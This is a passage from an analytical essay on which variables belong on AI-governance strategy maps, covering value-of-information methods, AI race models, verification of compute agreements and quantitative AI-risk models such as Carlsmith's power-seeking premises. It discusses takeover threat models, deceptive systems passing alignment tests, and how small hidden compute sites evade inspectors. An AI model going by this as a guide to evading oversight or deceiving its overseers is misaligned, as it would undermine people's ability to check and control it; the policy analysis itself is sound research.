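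A map maker who tested the variables separately would drop both, and the map would always recommend acting alone. Separate thresholds would fail too, because the chance of a match stays at 50 per cent as long as the second government's odds are even, however likely the first government is to adopt a given system. The treaty becomes the better option only if both probabilities change, for instance if each government is more than about 66 per cent likely to adopt the same system.

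Chen and Waggoner call information of this kind complementary. They give a less artificial example: temperature or dew point alone is little help in predicting rain, but knowing both helps a lot, because rain is likely when they are close. In AI strategy, information about two states' willingness to sign a treaty might also be complementary, since evidence that one is willing may be of little use without evidence about the other.

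The total Sobol index does detect the matching variables. Each has a first-order index of zero but a total index of 100 per cent, because all of the variation in the treaty's score comes from their interaction. This suggests that, when variables are independent, it is fairly safe to drop one if its total index is zero for the difference in score between every pair of options. Resilience does not affect the choice by this test, either alone or in combination with the other variables. A large total index does not prove that a variable affects the choice, because the variable may still never change which option is ahead.

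Another common shortcut is to change one variable at a time from a single starting scenario, which can miss variables that change the choice only in combination. Suppose the leader in the worked example starts from hard alignment and working verification, where the process wins by 60 to 20. The process still wins if alignment becomes easy, by 80 to 70, or if verification fails instead, by 30 to 20. But if both change, decisive action wins by 70 to 40.

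Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, found this shortcut of changing one variable at a time in about a third of the highly cited papers they reviewed. It works if a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, but few of the models were clearly of that kind. Using geometry, the researchers show that with ten variables, all the points the shortcut can reach lie within a region that makes up a quarter of one per cent of the possible combinations. On a map with seven variables and three states each, changing one variable at a time from the middle cell covers 15 of 2,187 cells.

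Testing sets of variables is safer than testing variables one at a time. Chen and Waggoner show that if all the variables are substitutes, fast methods can find a set worth at least 63 per cent as much as the best set of the same size. If some are complements, no fast method can guarantee any fraction of the best value. That is a serious problem for someone choosing among hundreds of data sources, but a map maker with seven candidate variables can check every set, because there are only 127, including 35 sets of three.

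Scoring every option in every cell is slow, but calculating the value of each set from those scores is easy. A map maker could begin with two states per variable, which leaves only 128 cells to score, and then add finer states only to the variables that look useful. This can still miss a useful variable if the choice changes within one of the broad states, for example when a "long" lead covers both nine months and three years.

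### What the results depend on

The value of a variable depends on which options are available. Suppose the leader can also choose a pause that always scores 45, because society's resilience hardly matters when dangerous AI is kept out of use. The pause is worse than the cooperative process on average, but if resilience is low, the process scores 34, 11 points less than the pause. With the pause available, learning the level of resilience is worth 5.5 points instead of nothing, almost as much as learning about verification. If decisive action is politically impossible and the process is the only option left, learning any variable is worth nothing.

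This makes the list of options at least as important as the list of variables. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Value of Information: Four Examples* noted that when choosing a career, working out the options is probably harder than picking one. The same may be true of AI strategy, where a new kind of treaty or a new way to inspect computer chips could make a previously irrelevant variable decisive. A map maker who drops a variable should record which options they compared, so that others know when to reconsider the variable.

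The value of learning the truth also depends on the probabilities. If the chance of easy alignment were 20 per cent, it would be only 2.8 points instead of 7. It rises to about 8.6 points at the 61 per cent threshold, then falls to 2.2 points at 90 per cent. Someone who is nearly certain that alignment is easy and someone who is nearly certain that it is hard may therefore both want to leave this variable off the map, even though they strongly disagree about it. For a map that many people will use, it seems better to calculate the value under several sets of probabilities and keep a variable if it matters under at least one reasonable set.

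Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may adjust the uncertainty in their inputs to get a more convenient result. In the worked example, an analyst who would rather not deal with verification could put its chance of working at 5 per cent. That would make decisive action the better option and lower the value of learning about verification from 6 points to 1.25.

Information also has its full value only if it is accurate and arrives in time. Suppose the leader can test whether alignment is easy, but the test is right only 80 per cent of the time. The test is then worth 3.4 points, about half as much as perfect knowledge. A test that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result leaves the chance of easy alignment just below the 61 per cent threshold. Real tests of alignment may be this unreliable, since a deceptive system could pass them. Waiting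 for a better test makes sense only if the leader gains more from the improvement than it loses from the delay. A leader who used most of a six-month lead to gain 7 points could easily end up worse off.

Some uncertainty can't be removed. In Straub and colleagues' example of the three protection systems, knowing the greatest load that the system will ever face would be worth €1.88 million, far more than knowing any other input. But nobody can know it in advance, so its high value is no reason to do more research. Likewise, if nobody can learn a variable in time, a map maker should average over its states when scoring the options instead of giving it a row or column. If the leader in the worked example could never learn about alignment, a map with verification alone would score 55, the highest score any map could reach.

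A variable that doesn't affect the choice may still be useful as a clue to one that does. Suppose verification works in 60 per cent of resilient societies and 20 per cent of fragile ones, perhaps because both depend on competent institutions. Its overall chance of working is still 40 per cent. But a leader who learns that resilience is low should now choose decisive action, which beats the process by 3 points in that case, so learning resilience is worth 1.5 points. The formula for the value of information works unchanged for correlated variables like these. Sobol indices are harder to use here because the standard ways of estimating them can't handle dependent data, as *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) explains.

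Finally, the formula assumes that nobody else reacts to what the decision-maker learns. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that information can have negative value if others do react. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker who doesn't know how strong a defender is makes only a minor attack. Once an AI system can observe and reveal the defender's strength, silence suggests weakness and encourages a major attack.

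Something similar could happen if a leading country announced that alignment was easy. Rivals might expect it to act alone, refuse to negotiate and prepare for conflict. If this reduced the leader's best available score from 70 to 50 when alignment is easy, and the score stayed the same when alignment is hard, the average would be 46, 3 points less than if the leader had chosen the cooperative process without running the test.

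## What alignment difficulty, actor count, verification and diffusion each change

A variable passes the decision test if two cells that differ only in that variable call for different strategies. Alignment difficulty, actor count, verification and diffusion can all pass, but they differ in how often they do and in how much of their effect the map's other variables already capture.

### Alignment difficulty

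Alignment difficulty interacts most with lead size. A lead gives a country time to build a powerful system before its rivals do, but the system is an advantage only if the country can control it. Suppose the leader is a year ahead, rivals can't copy its work, and attack is easier than protection. If making the system safe takes three months, the leader has nine months left to use it, and decisive action is attractive. If it takes three years, rivals will catch up long before the system is safe, and a cooperative process that slows everyone down looks better.

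Going slower helps only if safety research makes progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories racing through a takeoff in which the danger per month rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 per cent, so laboratories that go slower reach each level better prepared. If safety research teaches them nothing, going slower only means more months with dangerous systems, so even perfectly coordinated laboratories wouldn't slow down.

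"Hard" alignment could thus mean a problem that takes ten years to solve or one that research can't solve, and the advice about slowing down may differ between the two. Gan's result for the unsolvable case depends on the odd assumption that laboratories can't stop for good before AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The model includes the danger only until that point. The assumption is odd because stopping early would be the obvious option to consider if alignment were unsolvable.

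In an online discussion of AI strategy, one participant argued that people's models of the alignment problem, and their uncertainty about it, determine about 90 per cent of the variance in strategy. Another replied that people who hold the same view of alignment still disagree hugely about what to do, and attributed more of the variance to what different groups might agree to, how different kinds of conflict would unfold, and what happens inside a group nominally committed to safety. One commenter also said that nobody yet knew how the alignment problem should inform present-day policy.

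Nobody in the exchange offered data, so the 90 per cent is best read as a statement of confidence. The two sides may also have meant different things by variance, since the original claim could be about which strategy is best, while the reply is about why people disagree. Alignment difficulty could settle the best strategy and still explain little of the disagreement among people who all believe that alignment is hard. The reply's list of variables is its most useful part for a map maker, because what groups might agree to depends a good deal on verification and the number of parties, and a map built around alignment alone would omit both.

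One reason to leave alignment difficulty out of the map is that nobody may be able to observe it in time. Another came up in the comments on the post *How difficult is AI alignment*. The leader needs an AI system that can carry out the tasks that would make the world safe from other people's AI. A commenter suspected that the difficulty of those tasks depends more on the offence–defence balance than on alignment itself. If protection is easy, modest defensive systems may be enough, and the leader may be able to control those even if nobody can align a superintelligence. Someone replied that the balance was crucial, but that they suspected several factors mattered quite a bit.

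A map that includes the offence–defence balance therefore captures some of the effect of alignment difficulty. It captures the least of this effect where attack is easier, because the leader then needs very capable systems that it can trust. Decisive action is also most tempting in those cells.

### Actor count and the race to the precipice

The best-known formal argument about the number of developers comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model makes these assumptions:

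- There are *n* teams, and only the first AI matters.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost a team some of its chance of winning.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
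- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds.

The *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for any difference in skill. If μ is 5, it can make up for only a fifth of the largest possible difference.

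Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would gain by changing on its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But each team wins one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

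*s* = μ / (*en*)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

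| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| **Its own capability** | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When cutting corners matters a lot, five teams are more dangerous than two, regardless of what they know. When skill matters more, the effect of extra teams depends on information. Teams that know nothing take full precautions until there are more than ten of them. Teams that know only their own capability take risks only if they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one, so extra teams lower the risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team takes risks when the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely when there are more teams.

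In this model, a race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's capability than when they do. Inspections that revealed how close the rivals were could therefore make a race more dangerous, unless they also enforced some limit on it. Lower enmity never raises the risk in the model, but having fewer teams sometimes does. If a map can include only one fact about the actors, their hostility may therefore be more useful than their number.

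### Later race models

The effect of adding laboratories is less mixed in Gan's model. The risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four, and the takeoff shortens from about 28 months to 18 and then to less than 15. An extra laboratory raises the incentive to hurry because it reduces the share of the total danger that each laboratory causes and takes into account, and because it adds a rival from whom the others can win the commercial prize.

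These results assume that adding a laboratory doesn't increase the total danger at a given speed. Gan also tests the assumption that each laboratory adds a fixed danger of its own. Laboratories may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case as the number goes from one to five. Gan took the 75 per cent input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the direction and rough size of the changes come from the model.

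The gap in capability between actors can matter as much as their number. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. If the states are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it takes the risk of deploying while it is behind, and the danger falls when it catches up. A longer lead can therefore be more dangerous in that case, whereas *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* and most other maps treat a long lead as a source of safety.

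*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Participants who were losing a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous actions. People in an experiment have much less to lose than governments do, so this is evidence about the temptation, not about how often a state would give in to it.

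Competition can also offset the benefit of easier alignment. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of the trade-off between safety and performance by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. After a safety breakthrough, a company can build the same system more safely or build a more powerful one at the same risk as before. Competition pushes it towards more power, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

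The exception is a company that already builds the most powerful system it can. It cannot trade extra safety for performance, so any breakthrough lowers the risk. Small breakthroughs may therefore help least when companies are already fairly careful. Gan finds a milder version of the same effect. More productive safety research would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent.

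### When the number of actors changes the choice

Nearly all of these results are about how dangerous a race is, which is outcome sensitivity. The number of actors belongs on a map only if it changes which strategy is best, and it could do that most directly by making an agreement harder to keep.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooperative process scores 100 if every rival keeps the agreement and 0 if any of them breaks it, while decisive action scores 55. Each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the agreement. The process has an expected score of 90 with one rival but only about 35 with ten, because the chance that all ten comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Decisive action has the higher expected score once there are six or more rivals.

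But if inspections raise each rival's probability of complying to 99 per cent, ten rivals are about as manageable as one was before. The outcome in this example depends on whether the agreement would bind everyone who could wreck it, and the number of actors is only part of that. The example also exaggerates the effect of numbers. Governments influence one another, so their decisions to comply aren't independent. Ten rivals are also harder to stop by force than one, so the score of decisive action should fall too as the number of rivals grows.

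Actor count has a large effect on risk, but its effect on the choice of strategy depends on hostility, the distance between the rivals and, above all, verification. That is the best reason for leaving it off the map. A map maker could include it in verification by asking whether the parties could check an agreement that covered every actor able to build dangerous AI.

### Verification

Verification helps determine whether a government has the option of an agreement at all. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint but neither can rely on the other. Late in the Cold War, better ways of checking missiles made new kinds of arms control realistic and eventually led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The dilemma already affects AI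 policy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes the American vice president, JD Vance, as saying he didn't know whether to pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause as well.

The more a government could gain by cheating, the more reliable verification has to be. Suppose a government gains 50 points if it cheats undetected and loses 100 if inspectors catch it. It does better by complying if the chance of detection is above one third. If undetected cheating would win the whole race and so be worth 900 points, the chance would have to be above 90 per cent. A fast takeoff makes a secret head start more valuable, so the same inspections might deter cheating in a slow takeoff but not in a fast one.

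The best strategy can reverse depending on whether verification is possible. When alignment is hard and two countries are nearly level in AI development, a joint halt is probably best if each can check the other. Without such checks, a country that stops may lose the lead to a less careful rival, so it might do better to stay ahead and use its lead to work on safety. The number of actors bound by a rule also matters. In Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds all laboratories.

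Whether verification works today depends on what an agreement covers. Harack and colleagues judge that states can already check agreements to pool resources for a common goal, but can't yet check rules about what happens inside data centres. They think states probably could after five years of serious effort, though the prospects for checking rules on AI weapons would still be limited. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similarly hopeful assessment of many agreements, given enough political will, but finds that the vast majority of methods need years of research before anyone can use them. So a government that can't yet verify a moratorium might still be able to join a shared project, and a single row marked "verification fails" would hide that option.

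Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide checking computing power into three jobs, which are watching the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if a violation takes fewer and fewer chips. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, because the small sites that hold them look like ordinary buildings.

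| Size of site | Power | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000 H100-equivalents** | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot |
| **1,000 H100-equivalents** | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| **100 H100-equivalents** | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, because it fits in a 12-metre container |

The estimate that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable is based on one open-source analysis. Its image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that tries to hide a site makes their job harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and think the owners of roughly a million might remain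 unknown even after a thorough search.

A violation is also likely to take fewer chips as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and that number falls by two-thirds each year. It would drop below 10,000 in a little over two years, and inspectors who could reliably find a violation when the treaty began might no longer be able to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its proposal would be technically sufficient today but that advances in AI would weaken it. Verification therefore interacts most with diffusion, because whatever makes a capability cheaper to reproduce also makes it easier to hide.

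A halt to algorithmic progress would be even harder to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, too little hardware for any known method to detect reliably. Scher still sees some hope, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger and more visible computers to test them. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also probably in the tens of thousands, few enough to monitor. But if AI systems take over the research, anyone can copy them, and small models may run on consumer hardware.

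Even successful verification also doesn't help if an agreement covers the wrong thing. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such an accord may reduce risk by improving safety work, but it doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

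Some agreements might need little verification. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study pacts in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep to the pact because it is in their interest. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the size of the lead falls within a certain range. A map could therefore use lead size to show where a deal would hold. It would probably still need a row for verification, though with a lower standard of proof, because the leader presumably has to notice if the other side secretly pursues the technology it gave up.

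### Diffusion

Diffusion interacts more closely with lead size than with any other variable, because lead size describes one moment and diffusion determines how long the lead lasts. Suppose the leader is a year ahead, alignment is easy and attack is easier than protection. If rivals need the whole year to catch up, the leader has time for decisive action. If they can reproduce the leader's system within a month, its advantage may end before it has achieved anything, and an agreement or better defences would be wiser.

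The evidence is fairly good on one kind of diffusion, the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months on its general capability index. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months.

Other measures give longer gaps. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The British government's AI institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private questions. This may be because developers can tune a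 model to questions they have seen. If a map divides short leads from long ones at six months, the choice of benchmark could decide which row the user reads.

These gaps are an imperfect measure of how long a lead lasts. They could overstate it, because a rival government might steal a model long before anyone releases an equivalent. They could also understate it, because they cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leader might keep its best model private.

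Falling costs spread capabilities too. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell 13-fold a year, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. More people could then afford to use a capability once somebody had built it. The effect on who can build one would be smaller, since a frontier training run may stay expensive even as the resulting capabilities become cheap.

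Diffusion can also change the advice in opposite directions, depending on who receives the technology. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger that all of them share in full, so they stop racing and slow to the pace they would choose together. This stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. Gan notes that real releases come with delays, that laboratories would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would also read the findings.

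Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry instead about terrorists who could use AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. They want states to track chips and secure models against theft. Sharing AI technology among a few leading laboratories might ease a race, but its spread to thousands of small groups makes any advantage for attackers far more dangerous. A map with one row for "fast diffusion" would not distinguish between these cases.

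The strongest argument against giving diffusion its own row is that most of its effect on the main choice comes from changing the size of the lead. A map could replace "how far ahead is the leader?" with "how long will the lead last?" without adding cells. Diffusion to small groups would still need a place, perhaps as part of the offence–defence balance.

### Usable lead as a composite variable

The same idea can take in alignment difficulty. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer with more capability to spare will spend more of it on safety, though less than one might expect, because its advances leak out through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. What it can really spend on safety is the part of its lead that survives the leaks. One way to define a usable lead is

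usable lead = the shorter of (lead size, copying time) − time needed for safety work

If rivals can copy a system in four months, a leader that is twelve months ahead effectively has a four-month lead. If its safety work takes three months, its usable lead is one month. If the safety work takes more than four months, rivals will have the same capability before the leader can safely use its own.

Usable lead replaces three variables with one. With three states per variable, that reduces 27 combinations to three, and it would reduce the seven-variable map from 2,187 cells to 243. Usable lead also fits how people plan. Greenblatt's plans for misalignment risk, for example, start from the number of months available for safety work.

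But two leaders with the same amount of time to spare can need different remedies. A leader that is twelve months ahead, can't be copied in that time and needs eleven months for safety work also has one month to spare. It should look for ways to speed up safety research, while the leader in the earlier example would gain more from better security.

An average can also mislead. Suppose a lead lasts twelve months, and safety work will take either three months or twenty-one, with equal probability. The average usable lead is zero, but the leader will either have nine months to spare or be nine months short.

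The definition also leaves out how rivals respond. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres, because the state's own survival would be threatened whether the rival succeeded or lost control of its AI. If they are right, a country could have a long usable lead by this definition but no chance to use it, and trying to use it could start a conflict.

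We can test how much bad advice the composite produces with an invented example. In it, the leader is a year ahead, alignment is easy or hard, copying is slow or fast, and verification works or fails. The two outcomes for each variable are equally likely, and the three variables are independent.

| Alignment | Copying | Decisive action | Cooperative process, verification works | Cooperative process, verification fails |
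|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Slow | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Easy | Fast | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Hard | Slow or fast | 10 | 70 | 20 |

Someone without a map would choose the cooperative process and average 45 points. A map with all three variables has eight cells and raises the average to 60. The leader has a usable lead only if alignment is easy and copying is slow, so usable lead can replace those two variables. A map with usable lead and verification has four cells, and its user averages 57.5. Losing 2.5 points seems a small loss for a map with half as many cells.

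The lost points, however, come from choosing decisive action when alignment is hard and verification fails. "No usable lead" covers both hard alignment and easy alignment with fast copying. If verification fails, decisive action averages about 23 points across those cases and the process only 20, so a leader following the map would choose decisive action. That is right if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, the leader would be acting through systems the leader can't control. A map with just alignment difficulty and verification would also have four cells and average 57.5 points, and it would avoid this mistake, so in this example the composite is no better than dropping diffusion.

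Usable lead is probably most helpful for deciding how a leader should divide its time between safety work and other uses. It is a riskier guide for choosing between decisive action and a cooperative process, because hard alignment both uses up the leader's time and makes every rival's system dangerous, and that danger strengthens the case for an agreement.

### The four variables compared

The same example shows the effect of dropping one of the three variables. That effect depends on how bad a failed agreement is, so the last column repeats the calculation, scoring a process without working verification at 0 instead of 20.

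| Variable dropped | Points lost if a failed agreement scores 20 | Points lost if it scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 5 | 2.5 |
| Verification | 2.5 | 5 |
| Diffusion | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Alignment difficulty is the most valuable of the three if a failed agreement would leave everyone roughly where they started. Verification becomes the most valuable if failure would be a disaster, so people who fear that careful countries would disarm while others cheated should care more about it.

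The scores are invented, but there is a more general reason to expect alignment difficulty and verification to score higher than the other variables. Alignment difficulty mainly changes how well decisive action works, and verification mainly changes how well a cooperative process works. A map that omits either one rates an option as equally good in cells where it could succeed or fail completely, and none of the usual three variables corrects this.

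Diffusion is also a valuable variable, but a map can capture much of it by measuring how long a lead will last instead of how large it is today. Diffusion needs its own row mainly when the user is deciding about openness, security or chip exports, which affect who gets the technology.

Actor count has the weakest claim to a place on the map. In the example, if verification works, a crowded field would have to take more than 20 points off the cooperative process to change the advice in any cell. If verification fails, a loss of more than 10 would be enough, but both options are poor in that case. If extra rivals also make decisive action harder, the two effects partly cancel. Actor count should return to the map if an agreement needs the consent of many governments that don't trust one another, or if small groups become able to build dangerous AI by themselves.

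## Which inputs dominate the quantitative models of AI risk and progress

Quantitative models of how AI might cause a catastrophe and how fast it might improve can show which inputs affect a forecast most. But most of these models only produce a probability or a date, so a map maker has to work out separately whether the same inputs would change the choice of strategy.

### Six premises multiplied together

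In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides one kind of catastrophe into six premises, all of which would have to come true by 2070. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion.

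| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Overall risk if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
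| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
| That loss destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.4% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5 per cent, and the last column divides that product by each premise's probability. The third premise (alignment difficulty) and the fifth (whether people can contain the damage) have the most influence. If either were certain to be true, the risk would rise to about 13 per cent, and if either were false, catastrophe could not happen by this route. The last premise has little influence because Carlsmith is already nearly sure of it.

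The total is very unstable. Using low and high estimates for the premises, Carlsmith got results from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. The central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations were in mind, and by May 2022 it had risen above 10 per cent. The number of premises made less difference. A version with three premises also gave about 5 per cent, although Carlsmith warns that this is a weak test because he was already used to the longer version.

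Carlsmith doesn't compare ways of reducing the risk, and multiplying the probabilities isn't enough to rank them. Halving the probability of any premise halves the total, so the best target is the premise that is easiest to halve, but the model doesn't estimate how difficult that would be for each one. Some premises also combine several variables of a strategy map. The 65 per cent for the fourth, for example, partly reflects the number of developers, their varying caution and Carlsmith's pessimism about international coordination. Someone who wanted to know how much a treaty would help would first have to separate these.

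### Uncertainty about the probabilities

A health economist who writes as Froolow replaced Carlsmith's single probabilities with a range of opinions. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking about a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumes advanced AI is invented. For each question, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers together, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times.

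The results averaged about 9.6 per cent, but slightly more than half were below 3 per cent. Froolow's headline figure was about 1.6 per cent, which is the geometric mean of the odds converted back to a probability. With two estimates, the geometric mean would be the square root of the product of their odds.

Low results are common because one low probability is enough to make the product small. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent events, each with a probability of 50 per cent, so the risk is 25 per cent. If each probability is instead equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, the four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their average is still 25 per cent, but their median is 9 per cent.

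Readers objected that the average is the right number for a decision. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 40 per cent. The average is about 20 per cent, and about 200 of 1,000 such worlds would end in catastrophe. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2.5 per cent, and a government that used it to set its prevention budget would spend far too little.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which grew out of MTAIR, supports the objection. It describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's model built in Analytica, a modelling program. As users add uncertainty to Carlsmith's probabilities, the median risk falls from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, while the average barely changes. The effect on the median also depends on how the analyst frames the question. If the model requires six things to go right for survival, rather than six things to go wrong for catastrophe,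 adding uncertainty raises the median risk.

The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining forecasts. One commenter pointed to two large tests in which it beat the plain average, but recommended the average for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true. Disagreement about AI risk probably comes at least partly from such incompatible assumptions. Froolow's finding that many simulated worlds have a low risk can be right even if 1.6 per cent is the wrong probability to act on.

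Picking each answer separately also affected the average, because it treats a person's optimism about one premise as unrelated to their optimism about the next. If one person gives every premise 10 per cent and another gives every premise 99 per cent, their overall risks are one in a million and 94 per cent, which average 47 per cent. Mixing their answers at random, premise by premise, gives an average of 2.6 per cent. When Froolow kept each respondent's answers together, the survey's average risk rose from about 9.6 to 17.3 per cent, though missing answers may account for some of the difference.

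Froolow also looked for the questions that best distinguish low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. The most useful seemed to be whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. Answers to that question also explained almost all of the difference between self-described experts, who thought containment would fail about three times in four, and everyone else, who put the chance of failure at about half. Elsewhere in the essay, however, Froolow ranks the difficulty of alignment first. These two premises also have the most influence in Carlsmith's table, but their order is uncertain.

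The Analytica model shows where Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed. Their probabilities that the relevant AI systems would be feasible in time were spread almost evenly from low to high, while their probabilities for the last premise clustered near 100 per cent. The model doesn't rank the six inputs, and it adds another for how much weight to give the detailed argument compared with "outside views", such as the poor record of past predictions about technology. If the argument implies a risk of 10 per cent and the outside views imply 1 per cent, giving the argument three times the weight produces an estimate of 7.75 per cent, while equal weights produce 5.5 per cent. People at a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which gave the argument less weight than the default setting did.

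### Letting alignment win the race

Froolow's second study kept the survey but changed the structure of the model. In Carlsmith's version, AI either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, and the order of events doesn't matter. In Froolow's version, whichever of three outcomes comes first prevents the others: a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, a solution to alignment, or some other disaster.

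Respondents' median date for a solution to alignment was 2060, slightly later than their median date for an AI catastrophe, which was between 2054 and 2057 depending on how Froolow asked. A model that used only the medians would always have alignment arrive too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment first, so when the model samples from all the dates, alignment sometimes arrives in time. With sampling, the modelled risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent. Some of that probability moved to other bad outcomes, such as a totalitarian world government, so the total risk fell by less.

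This is structural uncertainty, or uncertainty about which events a model includes and how they affect one another. Parameter uncertainty is about the numbers. Froolow argues that people who discuss AI risk spend too much effort on numbers and too little on structure, and the second study shows that a plausible change of structure can lower the estimated risk by almost a third with the same survey answers. That doesn't show that structure matters more, since Carlsmith's low and high inputs moved the result 40-fold with the structure unchanged.

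Structure matters mainly because it determines which choices a model can represent. Carlsmith's model can be used to estimate whether delaying AI would help only if someone guesses how a delay would change each premise. Froolow's race model includes an effect of delay, because inventing advanced AI later gives alignment researchers more time. In that model, moving the invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of losing control, and a year's delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, though Froolow had little confidence in the second figure. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the danger completely, which makes extra time look more useful than it might be if safety came in small, unreliable steps.

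### Computing power and the speed of automation

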